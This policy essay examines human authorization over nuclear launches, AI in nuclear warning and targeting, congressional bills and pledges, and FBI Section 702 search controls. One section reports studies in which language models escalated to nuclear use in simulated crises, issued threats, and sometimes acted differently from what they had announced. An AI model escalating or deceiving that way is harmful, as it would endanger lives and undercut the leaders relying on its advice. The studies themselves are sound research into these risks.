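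Standing orders code-named Furtherance called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if only one of them had attacked. President Johnson revised the orders in 1968, and the last known advance permission ended in 1992. Like an engagement envelope, these orders authorized force in advance under set conditions. A coded lock would not have corrected their main fault, because a commander who acted under them would have had genuine authorization.

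### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often nicknamed the Dead Hand, for the same emergency. It entered service in 1985. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a colonel in the Soviet missile forces who worked on it, and from the journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed him for the book *The Dead Hand* (2009).

In their account, Soviet leaders would activate Perimeter in a crisis. It would then check whether it had lost contact with the high command and whether sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If both were true, the decision would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker, who could launch command rockets. These rockets carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. Soviet designers had also considered a fully automatic version, but Hoffman reports that the leadership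 rejected it.

Other accounts describe Perimeter as fully automatic, or as having an automatic mode. The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in 2011 that the system existed and was on duty. Russia has not published enough about the current design to show whether a launch still requires human action. The accounts from people who worked on the Soviet version deserve more weight than the nickname, but they can't show what Russia has changed since.

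If Perimeter still cannot launch without the officers in the bunker, human oversight of the launch is enforced. But those officers would have to decide knowing that explosions had occurred and that Moscow was silent, and perhaps little else. Yarynich argued that Perimeter could still make war less likely, because leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths would not have to launch on an uncertain warning. That is plausible, but it requires the sensors and the officers to be right when nobody is left to correct them.

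### Authorized or well judged

The US safeguards are meant to stop an unauthorized launch, and an unwise order from the president can still get past all of them. Dumbacher makes a similar distinction in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* between past reforms, which dealt with rogue commanders and accidents, and current proposals, which concern an unwise first strike.

The system must also launch when the president wants it to. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) describes a tension between preventing unauthorized use and always being able to launch. US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, measures crews' reliability as the probability that they will receive a valid order and take every step needed to carry it out (quoted in Hayes, 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*). By that measure, a crew that refused after careful thought would count as a failure, much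 as a crew with a broken radio would.

The two-person rule applies to technicians servicing a warhead, but not to the president's order to use it. The Congressional Research Service states that the president does not need the agreement of military leaders or Congress, and that neither can overrule the order. It quotes former CIA director Michael Hayden as saying the system is "not designed to debate the decision".

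There is a serious case for letting the president order a launch alone when missiles are already on their way. They could arrive from Russia in about 30 minutes, or from submarines in half that time, which may leave the president less than 10 minutes to decide. A required second approver might be dead or out of reach. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) argues that such emergencies are the exception, and that in most situations several people would have time to take part in the decision.

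Former officials say people would intervene if a president ordered a nuclear strike without warning. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would have asked why the president was considering nuclear weapons at all. Officers must refuse illegal orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and changes to the order more often than to refusal. Lawyers review the prepared strikes in advance, which would make it harder for an officer to call one illegal, even if the president had a terrible reason for choosing it.

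Two officials have tried to add an informal check. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about Richard Nixon's behavior, told military officials to come to him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a launch. Near the end of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked officers to call him if Trump ordered one. Knight-Boyle points out that subordinates would have had no duty to follow either instruction, and that the two men might have been unable to stop a launch.

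Engineers could enforce a second approval by, for example, dividing the unlocking codes so that the command center could send them only after the president and another official had each supplied a card. Congress might want this only for a first strike, but then the equipment would have to rely on the warning system to detect whether an enemy attack was under way. That system produced several false alarms during the Cold War. A law requiring a second approval might also face a constitutional challenge, because the president's launch authority comes from the role of commander in chief.

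### What Congress has written

Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The policy also covers how weapons function and how messages from command authorities are validated.

This fits the existing launch procedure well, since people compare the codes and turn the keys. But the section states a policy without a penalty and does not specify which actions people must perform or how many must take part. If one officer with a button replaced a squadron's ten officers with keys, the launch would still involve a human action. The section also leaves open whether the president must decide at the time or whether a standing order like Furtherance would count as a decision.

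Slotkin's bill would forbid the Defense Department to use AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon", and the bill's waiver does not apply to this ban. But "execution" usually means the steps after a decision, so on a narrow reading the bill would let AI decide to launch as long as people carried out the decision. Slotkin almost certainly did not intend this, and it would violate the current policy that only the president decides, but that policy is not a substitute for a clear statute.

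The Coons–Reed bill has the opposite gap. It would bar the secretary of defense from using autonomy or AI "for the decision to initiate the launch" of a nuclear weapon, except as another statute may provide. Once the president had decided, the bill would arguably still let software check the message, unlock the missiles and fire them. It is also unclear whether "for the decision" covers only software that decides or also software that helps the president decide.

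Liang reports that the Senate committee's version, in S.4784, extends the ban to a decision to initiate a "detonation" but omits Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons.

| Text | AI decides to launch | AI carries out a human's decision | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638 | Not directly addressed | Contrary to policy if it removes the required human actions | Enacted as a statement of policy |
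| Slotkin | Unclear | Banned | Bill |
| Coons–Reed | Banned | Not addressed | Bill |
| S.4784, as Liang describes it | Banned, for detonation too | No ban reported | Bill |

A US copy of Perimeter with officers in the bunker would probably satisfy section 1638. Without the officers, it would fall under the Coons–Reed ban, which covers "autonomy" as well as AI. Slotkin's ban covers only AI, and lawyers could argue over whether a few sensors and a fixed rule count as AI.

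Congress could close most of these gaps with a clause requiring that a person decide on each launch and that people carry out the acts that release the weapon. The clause should allow for warhead sensors, which already help trigger detonation without anyone deciding at that moment. It would still not require a second person to agree with the president.

### Nuclear controls and cheap drones

The United States has nearly 4,000 nuclear weapons and has not used one in war since 1945, while its conventional forces can strike 1,000 targets in a day. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that operating and modernizing US nuclear forces will cost $946 billion over ten years, or about $24 million a year for each weapon. Most of that money does not pay for locks, but no military would spend a similar amount on a $1,000 drone.

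The locks could be cheap, because a drone's computer can check a digital code. The communications and the people are harder to copy for drones. By one estimate, the US nuclear command network includes 250 separate systems, which must keep working during a nuclear attack. Drone crews often have to rely on radio links that an enemy can jam. An enemy can also recover a crashed drone and take it apart without getting past armed guards. Each drone would need its own code so that capturing one did not expose the rest.

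Staffing would be a smaller problem if drone operators only had to check orders, as missile crews do. Ten officers on duty for 50 missiles is one for every five, so a force of 1,000 drones would need 200 on duty at a time. Missile crews only have to confirm that an order is genuine, because planners have already chosen the targets, and targets such as missile silos don't move. A drone operator has to judge whether a particular vehicle is a rocket launcher, which can't be done by matching codes.

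Drones are easier to control than nuclear weapons in one respect. Nuclear designers have to make sure that a weapon will work when the president orders its use, because deterrence depends on that. Outside missile defense, an army can usually accept a lock that sometimes blocks a legitimate drone strike because the drone received no valid code.

The most useful feature to copy is that the weapon cannot work until people supply something it needs. A drone could leave its base without the code that enables its warhead, and its targeting software would be unable to generate that code. Two-person control would suit decisions that are rare even in a drone war, such as releasing 400 munitions over a district or enlarging the area in which they may attack. The munitions could require a code from each of two officers before accepting the new limits, and a few minutes' delay would matter little for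 a mission planned the day before.

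## AI in nuclear warning and advice to leaders

Launch codes and keys work the same way whether a president is responding to a real attack or a false alarm. The president would have only a few minutes to decide and would have to rely on what officers reported from satellites and radars. If AI had filtered and interpreted that information, a person would still make the decision, but might have no time to check the AI's interpretation.

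AI could contribute at five stages.

| Stage | The question | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Has anyone launched a missile? | Pick out a launch in satellite and radar data |
| Assessment | Is the alarm genuine, and who is attacking what? | Combine sensor data with intelligence and estimate how reliable they are |
| Planning of options | What could the president do? | Draft, compare and rank responses |
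| Targeting | What would each response hit? | Find targets, such as mobile missile launchers, and match weapons to them |
| Launch order | How does the decision reach the crews? | Compose, check or send the order |

Official statements suggest that AI is in use at the earlier stages, but they are vague. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret "vast data streams", according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Those streams could come from missile-warning satellites or maintenance records. The previous commander, General Anthony Cotton, said in October 2024 that AI could help integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities, which sounds more like planning.

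Guerra (2024) writes in *Modernizing Arms Control* that nuclear command systems already include some automation that uses older AI, and that China's military wants AI to support decisions in its own system. At the time, no country had announced a plan to fully automate its nuclear forces.

### The alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defense headquarters in Colorado, at Strategic Air Command and at the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a test scenario had entered the live warning computers. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and established within about six minutes that the attack was not real. By then, fighters and the president's emergency command plane had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

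On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signaled that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning center, had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was genuine. After about five minutes he reported that it was false. Petrov later told the journalist David Hoffman that he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new. Ground radars had detected nothing, though any missiles would still have been beyond the horizon. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket launches.

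In the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, people could check the warning against other information. In 1979 the fault lay between the sensors and the screens, so a call to the sensor crews exposed it. In 1983 the satellites were wrong, and Petrov had to weigh their signals against what he knew about how a war would probably start. Software that merges satellite, radar and intelligence data into one assessment could remove this kind of check. If the display showed only "attack, 97 percent confidence" and not the separate readings, an officer would not know whether three sensors agreed or one had failed.

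Still, the two alarms don't prove that people can be relied on to catch such errors. Petrov was partly guessing, and his reasoning would have led him to dismiss a small surprise attack on the Soviet leadership as a false alarm. He also could not launch missiles himself, so a wrong report from him would not necessarily have led to war. If officers had believed a false alarm and their leaders had retaliated, nobody might have survived to record it, so the known cases are bound to be ones that ended well. AI might even have helped in 1979, because a program that compared the screens with the raw sensor data could have found the discrepancy in seconds.

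Most alarms from a more accurate warning system would still be false, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a real attack comes once in 500 years and the system always detects it. If the system raises a false alarm every 10 years, there will be 50 false alarms for each real one, so 98 percent of alarms will be false. If AI reduces the false alarms to one every 100 years, 83 percent will still be false. But most officers will then never see a false alarm in their careers, and they may be more inclined to believe the first one they see.

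Nobody can measure well how reliable an AI warning system would be, because there has never been a nuclear missile attack to learn from. Guerra points out that developers would have to train such a system largely on simulations and substitute data, which may contain untested assumptions. She worries that it could mistake unusual radar reflections from the atmosphere for missiles, or a routine military exercise for preparations to strike. Engineers can try to make the system's reasoning visible, but checking that reasoning takes up time the system was meant to save.

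### Which pledges cover the information

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form that people will control the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects these statements, which vary in scope.

| State and date | Wording | The decision | The information behind it |
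|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Human control and involvement for all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on use | Covered | Covered |
| United States, May 2026 | A human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Covered | Covered |
| United States and China, November 2024 | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Covered | Not covered |
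| China, November 2025 | Humans take "ultimate responsibility", and relevant weapons are under human control | Covered indirectly | Not mentioned |
| Russia, 2026 | Human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" in the nuclear field | Covered | Unclear |
| India, February 2026 | Decisions "will remain under human control" | Covered | Not covered |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on use | Covered | Only through a 2024 document it endorsed |

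The joint statement by Presidents Biden and Xi calls for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a leader who launched them because an AI system falsely reported an attack would still have complied with it. China's 2025 white paper on arms control has a similar gap. It calls for human control to "prevent unauthorized actions", but a launch based on a false warning could be fully authorized.

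The word "informing" extends the American, British and French pledges to warning and assessment. Pakistan accepted the same language when it endorsed the outcome document of a 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI. The Trump administration kept the language in a May 2026 report for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference and promised to apply it "in all cases". But the older version required human involvement in every critical action, while the new one requires "a human" in the loop for informing the president. A government could therefore argue that one analyst at the end of a long automated process is enough.

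The meaning of "in the loop" is also unclear at this stage. The Pentagon's usual definition is about operators who select and authorize targets, and a warning system does not engage targets. But Baum and Laux's test for weapons can be adapted. An officer would be in the loop if an alarm could not go to the president until the officer had judged it genuine, but not if the officer could only comment on an alarm that the president would see anyway.

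Russia has objected to international agreements that use the terms "meaningful human control", "context-appropriate human control and judgement", "reliability" and "explainability", because international law does not define them. Russia has a point, but its own promise of a "decisive role" for human judgment is no better defined. In the statements that the Arms Control Association reproduces, Russia does not propose a precise alternative to the terms it rejects.

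### The General Assembly's vote

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution, its first on AI in nuclear command. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that contain AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies for doing this and to confirm that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons.

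The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The nine opponents were six nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea) and Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained. The committee vote on 6 November had been nearly the same, at 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions.

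Britain and France thus voted against a text that cites their own pledge on "informing and executing", perhaps because of its other contents. The text describes the elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use, which is hard for a government that relies on deterrence to endorse. It also includes a request that states tell international forums how they keep people in control. The United States did give a reason for opposing a companion resolution on military AI in general. It feared a "global governance regime" with centralized control over the technology, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025).

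The Assembly put the nuclear question on its agenda again for 2026. When its disarmament committee discussed military AI in October, the United States argued that the UN was the wrong place for the subject, PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports. On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons issued their own demand for human control. Their declaration names early warning systems, so it covers information as well as decisions. But all nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

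### Language models in simulated crises

If AI helps plan a president's options, it matters which options it tends to favor. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear superpowers in 21 games, for a total of 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

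At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, and a model threatened a strategic nuclear attack in about three-quarters of them. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower step that a simulated accident escalated to all-out war. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and strikes. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

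Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a fixed last turn. It lost all its open-ended games against other models and won 75 percent of those with a deadline. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe under one set of conditions may be aggressive under another. He acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, whose other features may have contributed. A fixed last turn also differs from having ten minutes to think, because it gives the losing side a reason to gamble but doesn't limit how long the model can take to answer.

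The models' predictions may be more relevant to the assessment stage than their choices are. The predictions were often accurate in open-ended games but failed at some crucial moments. In one game, GPT-5.2 made a nuclear threat and did not carry it out. Claude, which was far ahead near the end of the game, interpreted this as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. In another game, Gemini noted that its opponent's false alarms might conceal preparations for a real attack, but predicted that the opponent would stop short of one.

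*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of simpler questions. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the AI company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and the wording. They gave each version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models had to recommend not escalating, threatening conventional or nuclear force, or using it. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

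The answers also changed when the researchers repeated the same prompt. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, did this on 42 percent. An officer who asked such a model once could not tell that asking again might produce the opposite advice. The researchers used a setting that allows some randomness, and a stricter one would probably make the answers more consistent, but consistency would not make them right. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

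Jensen and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar results. In one, by Rivera and others, most models escalated suddenly in games among invented countries. In the other, by Lamparth and others, models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a conflict between the United States and China. In a study by Touchent, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

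### From a game to a real adviser

GPT-5.2 took part in both of the 2026 studies, with very different results. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games against Payne's other players but recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers to the benchmark. Part of the gap comes from the number of chances. Each side made about 16 choices in an average game. If a model had a 1.9 percent chance of choosing nuclear use each time, the highest rate in the benchmark, it would do so at least once in about 26 percent of games:

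1 − (1 − 0.019)¹⁶ ≈ 0.26

The rest probably comes from what the models were playing for. Payne's games ended with a winner and a loser. The instructions described one leader as "unpredictable", and some scenarios stated that an opportunity might not come again. A model that behaved recklessly may have been playing its assigned role well. Payne himself calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

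The benchmark is closer to advice, because its models recommended an action to someone else, but they could not ask for more information, consult allies or send a private message, as real advisers do. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the crisis questions, the models chose it 19 percent of the time, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. The study also had no human answers for comparison. A military system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, so Jensen and colleagues want developers to test each such system separately. Both studies also used models that are no longer the newest.

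No human leader took part in the games or the benchmark, so neither measures how much a model's advice would sway one, and both are a poor guide to how often an AI adviser would bring a president closer to nuclear war. They are better evidence against approving such an adviser based on one reassuring test, since the same model can be cautious in one setting and not in another. A model may also be more likely to influence a president through the options it drafts than by recommending a strike. If it drafts four options and three include a nuclear threat, a president who picks the mildest of those three may think the choice is moderate.

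### The proposed ban on nuclear targeting

Senator Gillibrand's bill would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons or select their targets. The U.S. Senate summary also puts nuclear applications in the same "high-consequence" class as lethal targeting software, so they would need written approval, realistic tests and continued monitoring. Read together, these provisions would still allow AI, with approval, in nuclear warning and assessment. Congress would normally receive 15 days' notice before the department put such a system into operation. In extraordinary circumstances, the notice could come up to 48 hours afterwards, which might be too late in a nuclear crisis.

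The case for using AI is strongest at the warning stage. If officers took eight minutes to detect and assess an attack and AI reduced this to five, the president would gain three minutes, a lot for someone who has only ten. Better warning could also prevent retaliation for an attack that never happened. These are good arguments, and Gillibrand's ban would not affect them much because it leaves room for AI at that stage.

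The arguments for using AI are weaker for targeting. Planners have months to choose fixed targets such as missile silos, so AI would save useful time mainly against targets that move, such as missile launchers on trucks. But a country hides its launchers so that it can retaliate after an attack. If it believed American software could find them all, it would have a reason to launch early in a crisis. Guerra reports that China already sees American surveillance, together with long-range precision missiles, as a threat to its ability to strike back. Supporters of AI targeting could reply that destroying an enemy's missiles before launch would save American lives, but that is true only if the software finds nearly all of them, and a president might not know beforehand whether it had.

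The president also might not get the time that faster processing saves. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, warns that faster processing encourages a faster pace of operations, which could weaken human oversight of both plans and decisions. A military that could assess an attack in five minutes might redesign its procedures to respond faster.

On balance the ban seems reasonable but would be difficult to apply. Guerra notes that all the major US commands have received the same AI decision-support software, and American commanders want closer coordination between conventional and nuclear operations. If a program finds a mobile launcher for a conventional strike and a planner then assigns a nuclear weapon to it, it would be unclear whether AI had selected a nuclear target. A clearer rule would require people to establish the location and identity of every nuclear target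 from evidence that the software had not interpreted. That would take longer, but there is time to do it for most nuclear targets.

### Checking another state's promise

China and the United States would each have little means of knowing whether the other obeyed such a ban. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals, expired in early 2026. It allowed inspectors to visit bases and count missiles, but software is much harder to inspect. The same computers can run a program that only displays radar data or one that interprets it, and technicians can replace one with the other after the inspectors leave. No state would want to show a rival its warning software, because the rival could learn how to deceive it. Even a complete copy of the program would not show whether officers question its output or merely pass it on.

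A state that wants to frighten its rivals may also prefer not to prove that a human could stop a nuclear launch. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) which suggest that a nuclear threat can be more credible when an automated system backs it, because people have less power to hold back. Outsiders still disagree about whether Russia's Perimeter system can launch without human officers.

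Most proposals treat full verification as unachievable and try to build confidence in other ways. The General Assembly wants states to publish their policies and, as far as national security allows, to describe how they carry them out. In 2021, a US commission on AI recommended that the United States hold separate talks with Russia and China about the effects of AI on crises. According to the Arms Control Association, as of July 2026 the major nuclear powers were not holding talks on how to implement or enforce the human-in-the-loop principle.

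Guerra proposes that the United States start by passing its own law. She supports a bill by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu that would deny funds to nuclear systems that act without human oversight, including the processes that inform a launch. Breaking such a law would carry more political risk than ignoring a presidential statement, and Chinese officials could read the law and follow the debates about it in Congress. They still could not see whether a classified system complied, and China has no comparable legislature to make a matching promise believable. Guerra considers a law essential but insufficient.

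She also recommends that the two countries notify each other of missile launches. This may be the most practical idea, because neither side would have to inspect the other's software or trust the other's description of it. A Chinese officer who had been notified of an American test launch that morning would have reason to doubt the alarm, whatever program had raised it.

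## Human authorization in AI surveillance

A lock can block a missile launch or a drone strike until a person approves it, but surveillance usually has no single moment at which to require approval. An analyst searches for a name, then for a phone number, then for everyone who has called that number. Each search does little harm by itself, but the combined results can harm someone by revealing, for example, where they sleep, whom they meet and what they believe.

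People affected by surveillance seldom learn of it, so they can't object. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the FBI used 7,413 search terms associated with Americans in a single collection of foreign intelligence in the year to November 2025. In 2025 the government gave notice in only six criminal proceedings that it intended to use certain information gathered under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA).

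Until recently, the time people needed to search and read information limited how many others they could watch. AI removes much of that limit, which helps explain why Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans.

### What the bills would require

Surveillance involves several steps, and approval of one does not necessarily cover the next. An agency collects data, someone searches it for a particular term, someone analyzes the results, and the results may go into a profile of a person.

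Slotkin's bill would forbid the Defense Department to use AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis", meaning a legal reason that applies to the particular person and that someone could state. The bill doesn't require a written record, name an official to check the reason or set a time by which it must exist, so a lawyer could work it out after the search. The bill would also ban using AI "solely" to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, but an official watching a protest partly to protect a nearby base could claim that the ban didn't apply. The secretary could not waive either restriction, because the bill's waiver covers only weapons.

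The Coons–Reed bill appears stricter because it would require the department to get a warrant from a judge, based on probable cause of a crime, before using AI to monitor, track, profile or target someone in the United States. For "collection, querying, or analysis", however, it would require only that the Constitution permit the activity. An analyst might therefore need a warrant to profile a person but not to run the searches that make up the profile. The clause also exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". On a broad reading, any surveillance that another law already allows without a warrant could continue, so the warrant requirement would add very little.

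Coons and Reed's bill would also require a privacy impact assessment for AI that uses certain protected personal records. But it would exempt autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems" from its reviews. The department could therefore argue that surveillance software, which is not a weapon, needs no assessment.

Gillibrand's bill would prohibit the use of AI for domestic surveillance of Americans, with exceptions that include cybersecurity and force protection. The bill's summary also puts domestic surveillance in the same "high-consequence" class as lethal targeting software, so any permitted use would presumably need the same senior approval before deployment. The summary does not mention approval for individual searches.

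| Text | Who must approve | What they approve | Before which step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | Nobody named | Nothing, though a legal basis must exist for each person | None specified |
| Coons–Reed | A judge | A warrant, unless another law allows the activity | Monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting, but not collection, querying or analysis as such |
| Gillibrand | An under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The AI application as a whole | Deployment of the software |
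| S.4784 | No approver reported | Unclear | Unclear |

Liang describes the surveillance protections in S.4784, the Senate's defense bill, as less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals. This matters because S.4784 is the text most likely to become law. All four texts apply only to the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency (NSA) but not the FBI. The FBI has the most instructive record of turning a legal duty about searches into a software setting.

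### How the FBI changed its search software

Section 702 of FISA, enacted in 2008, let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. If a target emails someone in Ohio, the government collects that message too. FBI staff can search the data for Americans by name, phone number or email address. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, and the FBI receives data on about 3 percent of targets.

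To meet the legal standard for a search, the person running it must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and design it to avoid retrieving much else. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) describes how often staff failed to apply this standard. They searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and for people arrested during the 2020 protests. Both were "batch jobs", in which a user runs many searches at once on a single justification, so one bad decision can produce thousands of improper searches.

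In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the program, found that the FBI's practices violated the statute and the Constitution. From 2019 the software required users to label searches for Americans and give a reason before seeing the contents, but they could pick the reason from a menu. The court later doubted that a menu choice amounted to a statement of facts.

The most important change came in the summer of 2021, when the FBI began requiring users to opt in to searching Section 702 data. Its systems had previously included the data unless users excluded it, and many people searched it without knowing. The FBI also began requiring a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches. That fall, it replaced the menu with a box in which users had to explain the facts.

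Some users still found ways to open the results without entering an explanation. In September 2023 the FBI changed the software to require the explanation before running the search, which stopped those workarounds. It also extended the requirement for a lawyer's approval to batches of any size. In April 2024 Congress put most of these controls into law and added that a supervisor or lawyer must approve every search for an American, except in certain emergencies. The FBI allows only lawyers to give this approval.

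### The yearly counts

| December to November | FBI searches for Americans | Main changes during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 852,894 | New internal audit office |
| 2020–21 | 2,964,643 | Data excluded by default; lawyer's approval for large batches; written explanations |
| 2021–22 | 119,383 | Deputy director's approval for politicians, journalists and similar cases |
| 2022–23 | 57,094 | Penalties for repeated carelessness; one major search system loses access to the data |
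| 2023–24 | 5,518 | Lawyer's approval for every search for an American |
| 2024–25 | 7,413 | No comparable change reported |

The count fell by 96 percent in the year after the default changed. This exaggerates the effect, because batch jobs for one investigation into foreign hackers had inflated the figure for 2020–21. Compared with 2019–20, the fall was 86 percent. The latest change was a 34 percent increase, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence calls slight.

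The FBI has also removed duplicates from its count since the report for 2022, so a term that ten agents search for counts once. This is why an online encyclopedia's article, *FBI Section 702 query violations*, gives much higher figures: 3.4 million for 2021 and about 204,000 for 2022. The FBI counts search terms rather than people, so one American might account for ten terms, including a passport number and several email addresses. A batch of 50 searches that includes one American counts as 50 searches for Americans.

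Compliance improved as well. Justice Department lawyers found that 9.4 percent of the searches they reviewed in 2021 failed the legal standard, and 3.1 percent in 2022. In the year after the 2024 law, they reviewed 9,089 searches for Americans, including duplicates, and found that 68 (0.7 percent) failed the standard. Another 59 broke a procedural rule, usually because the user had no lawyer's approval. The *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, gives a similar compliance rate of 98.5 percent for part of the same period.

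### Software, lawyers and fear of discipline

In April 2022 the court wrote that the change of default was the "only apparent explanation" for the first large fall. That is persuasive for accidental searches, which the new setting largely eliminated. But the approval rule for large batches began the same summer as the new default, and those batches had produced tens of thousands of improper searches. The new default also would not have stopped the search for campaign donors if the person running it had wanted Section 702 data.

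The causes of the 90 percent fall in 2023–24 are harder to identify. The lawyer's approval began partway through that year, but the FBI had also just introduced penalties and removed the data from a system that searched many databases together. Staff told the inspector general that colleagues disliked the paperwork, were tired of audits and worried about "FISA jail", their name for the consequences of an improper search. None of those who ran searches said they were reluctant themselves. Neither the FBI nor anyone in the Justice Department had analyzed why the number fell, so it is not known how much of the change came from software rather than rules, training or fear.

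Of the 68 searches that failed the legal standard, 37 contained typing errors and 13 were broader than they should have been, mostly because users left out limits that a lawyer had approved. Almost three-quarters of the failures therefore came from how someone entered the search. The software could prevent most of these errors by taking the search directly from the approved form, just as a signature tied to one exact strike prevents a different strike.

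The FBI's main system is too old to incorporate the approval forms. Users instead type the lawyer's name and the date of approval, which the system can't check against a form. The system prompts them for these details only if they have labelled the search as one for an American. Reviewers found 57 searches for Americans that staff had mislabelled as searches for foreigners and run without approval. The software enforces the default setting, but the lawyer's approval still depends largely on the user's honesty and care.

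### Searches that nobody counted

In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned of a filter in the FBI's main system. A user looking at a foreign target's messages could pick a person from a list of those in contact with the target and read only that person's messages. The lawyers concluded that using the filter this way was a search and needed the same approval as any other. But the system had not recorded each use of the filter, so they could not check past searches. They thought most, but not necessarily all, would have met the legal standard.

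The problem may have continued. On 17 March 2026 the court objected to filter tools that agencies had built to process messages, according to a New York Times report described by The American Prospect. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, says that the FBI had been using a filter similar to the one the department shut down, and that the NSA and CIA reportedly have similar tools. If so, the official counts for 2025 are incomplete. The court's opinion is still classified, so outsiders can't tell how many searches are missing.

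Unrecorded filtering weakens the evidence for the whole reform. It may explain only a little of the fall from millions of searches to a few thousand, but the compliance rate applies only to searches that reviewers could see. The inspector general also relied on the department's lawyers and did not independently examine individual searches.

### A lapsed law that still operates

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. Collection continues because existing court orders remain valid, under the old rules, until they expire (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). In March the court reportedly renewed its approval for a year, so the program can run until 17 March 2027, by the Brennan Center's calculation. After that, without a new law, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign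 power or its agent.

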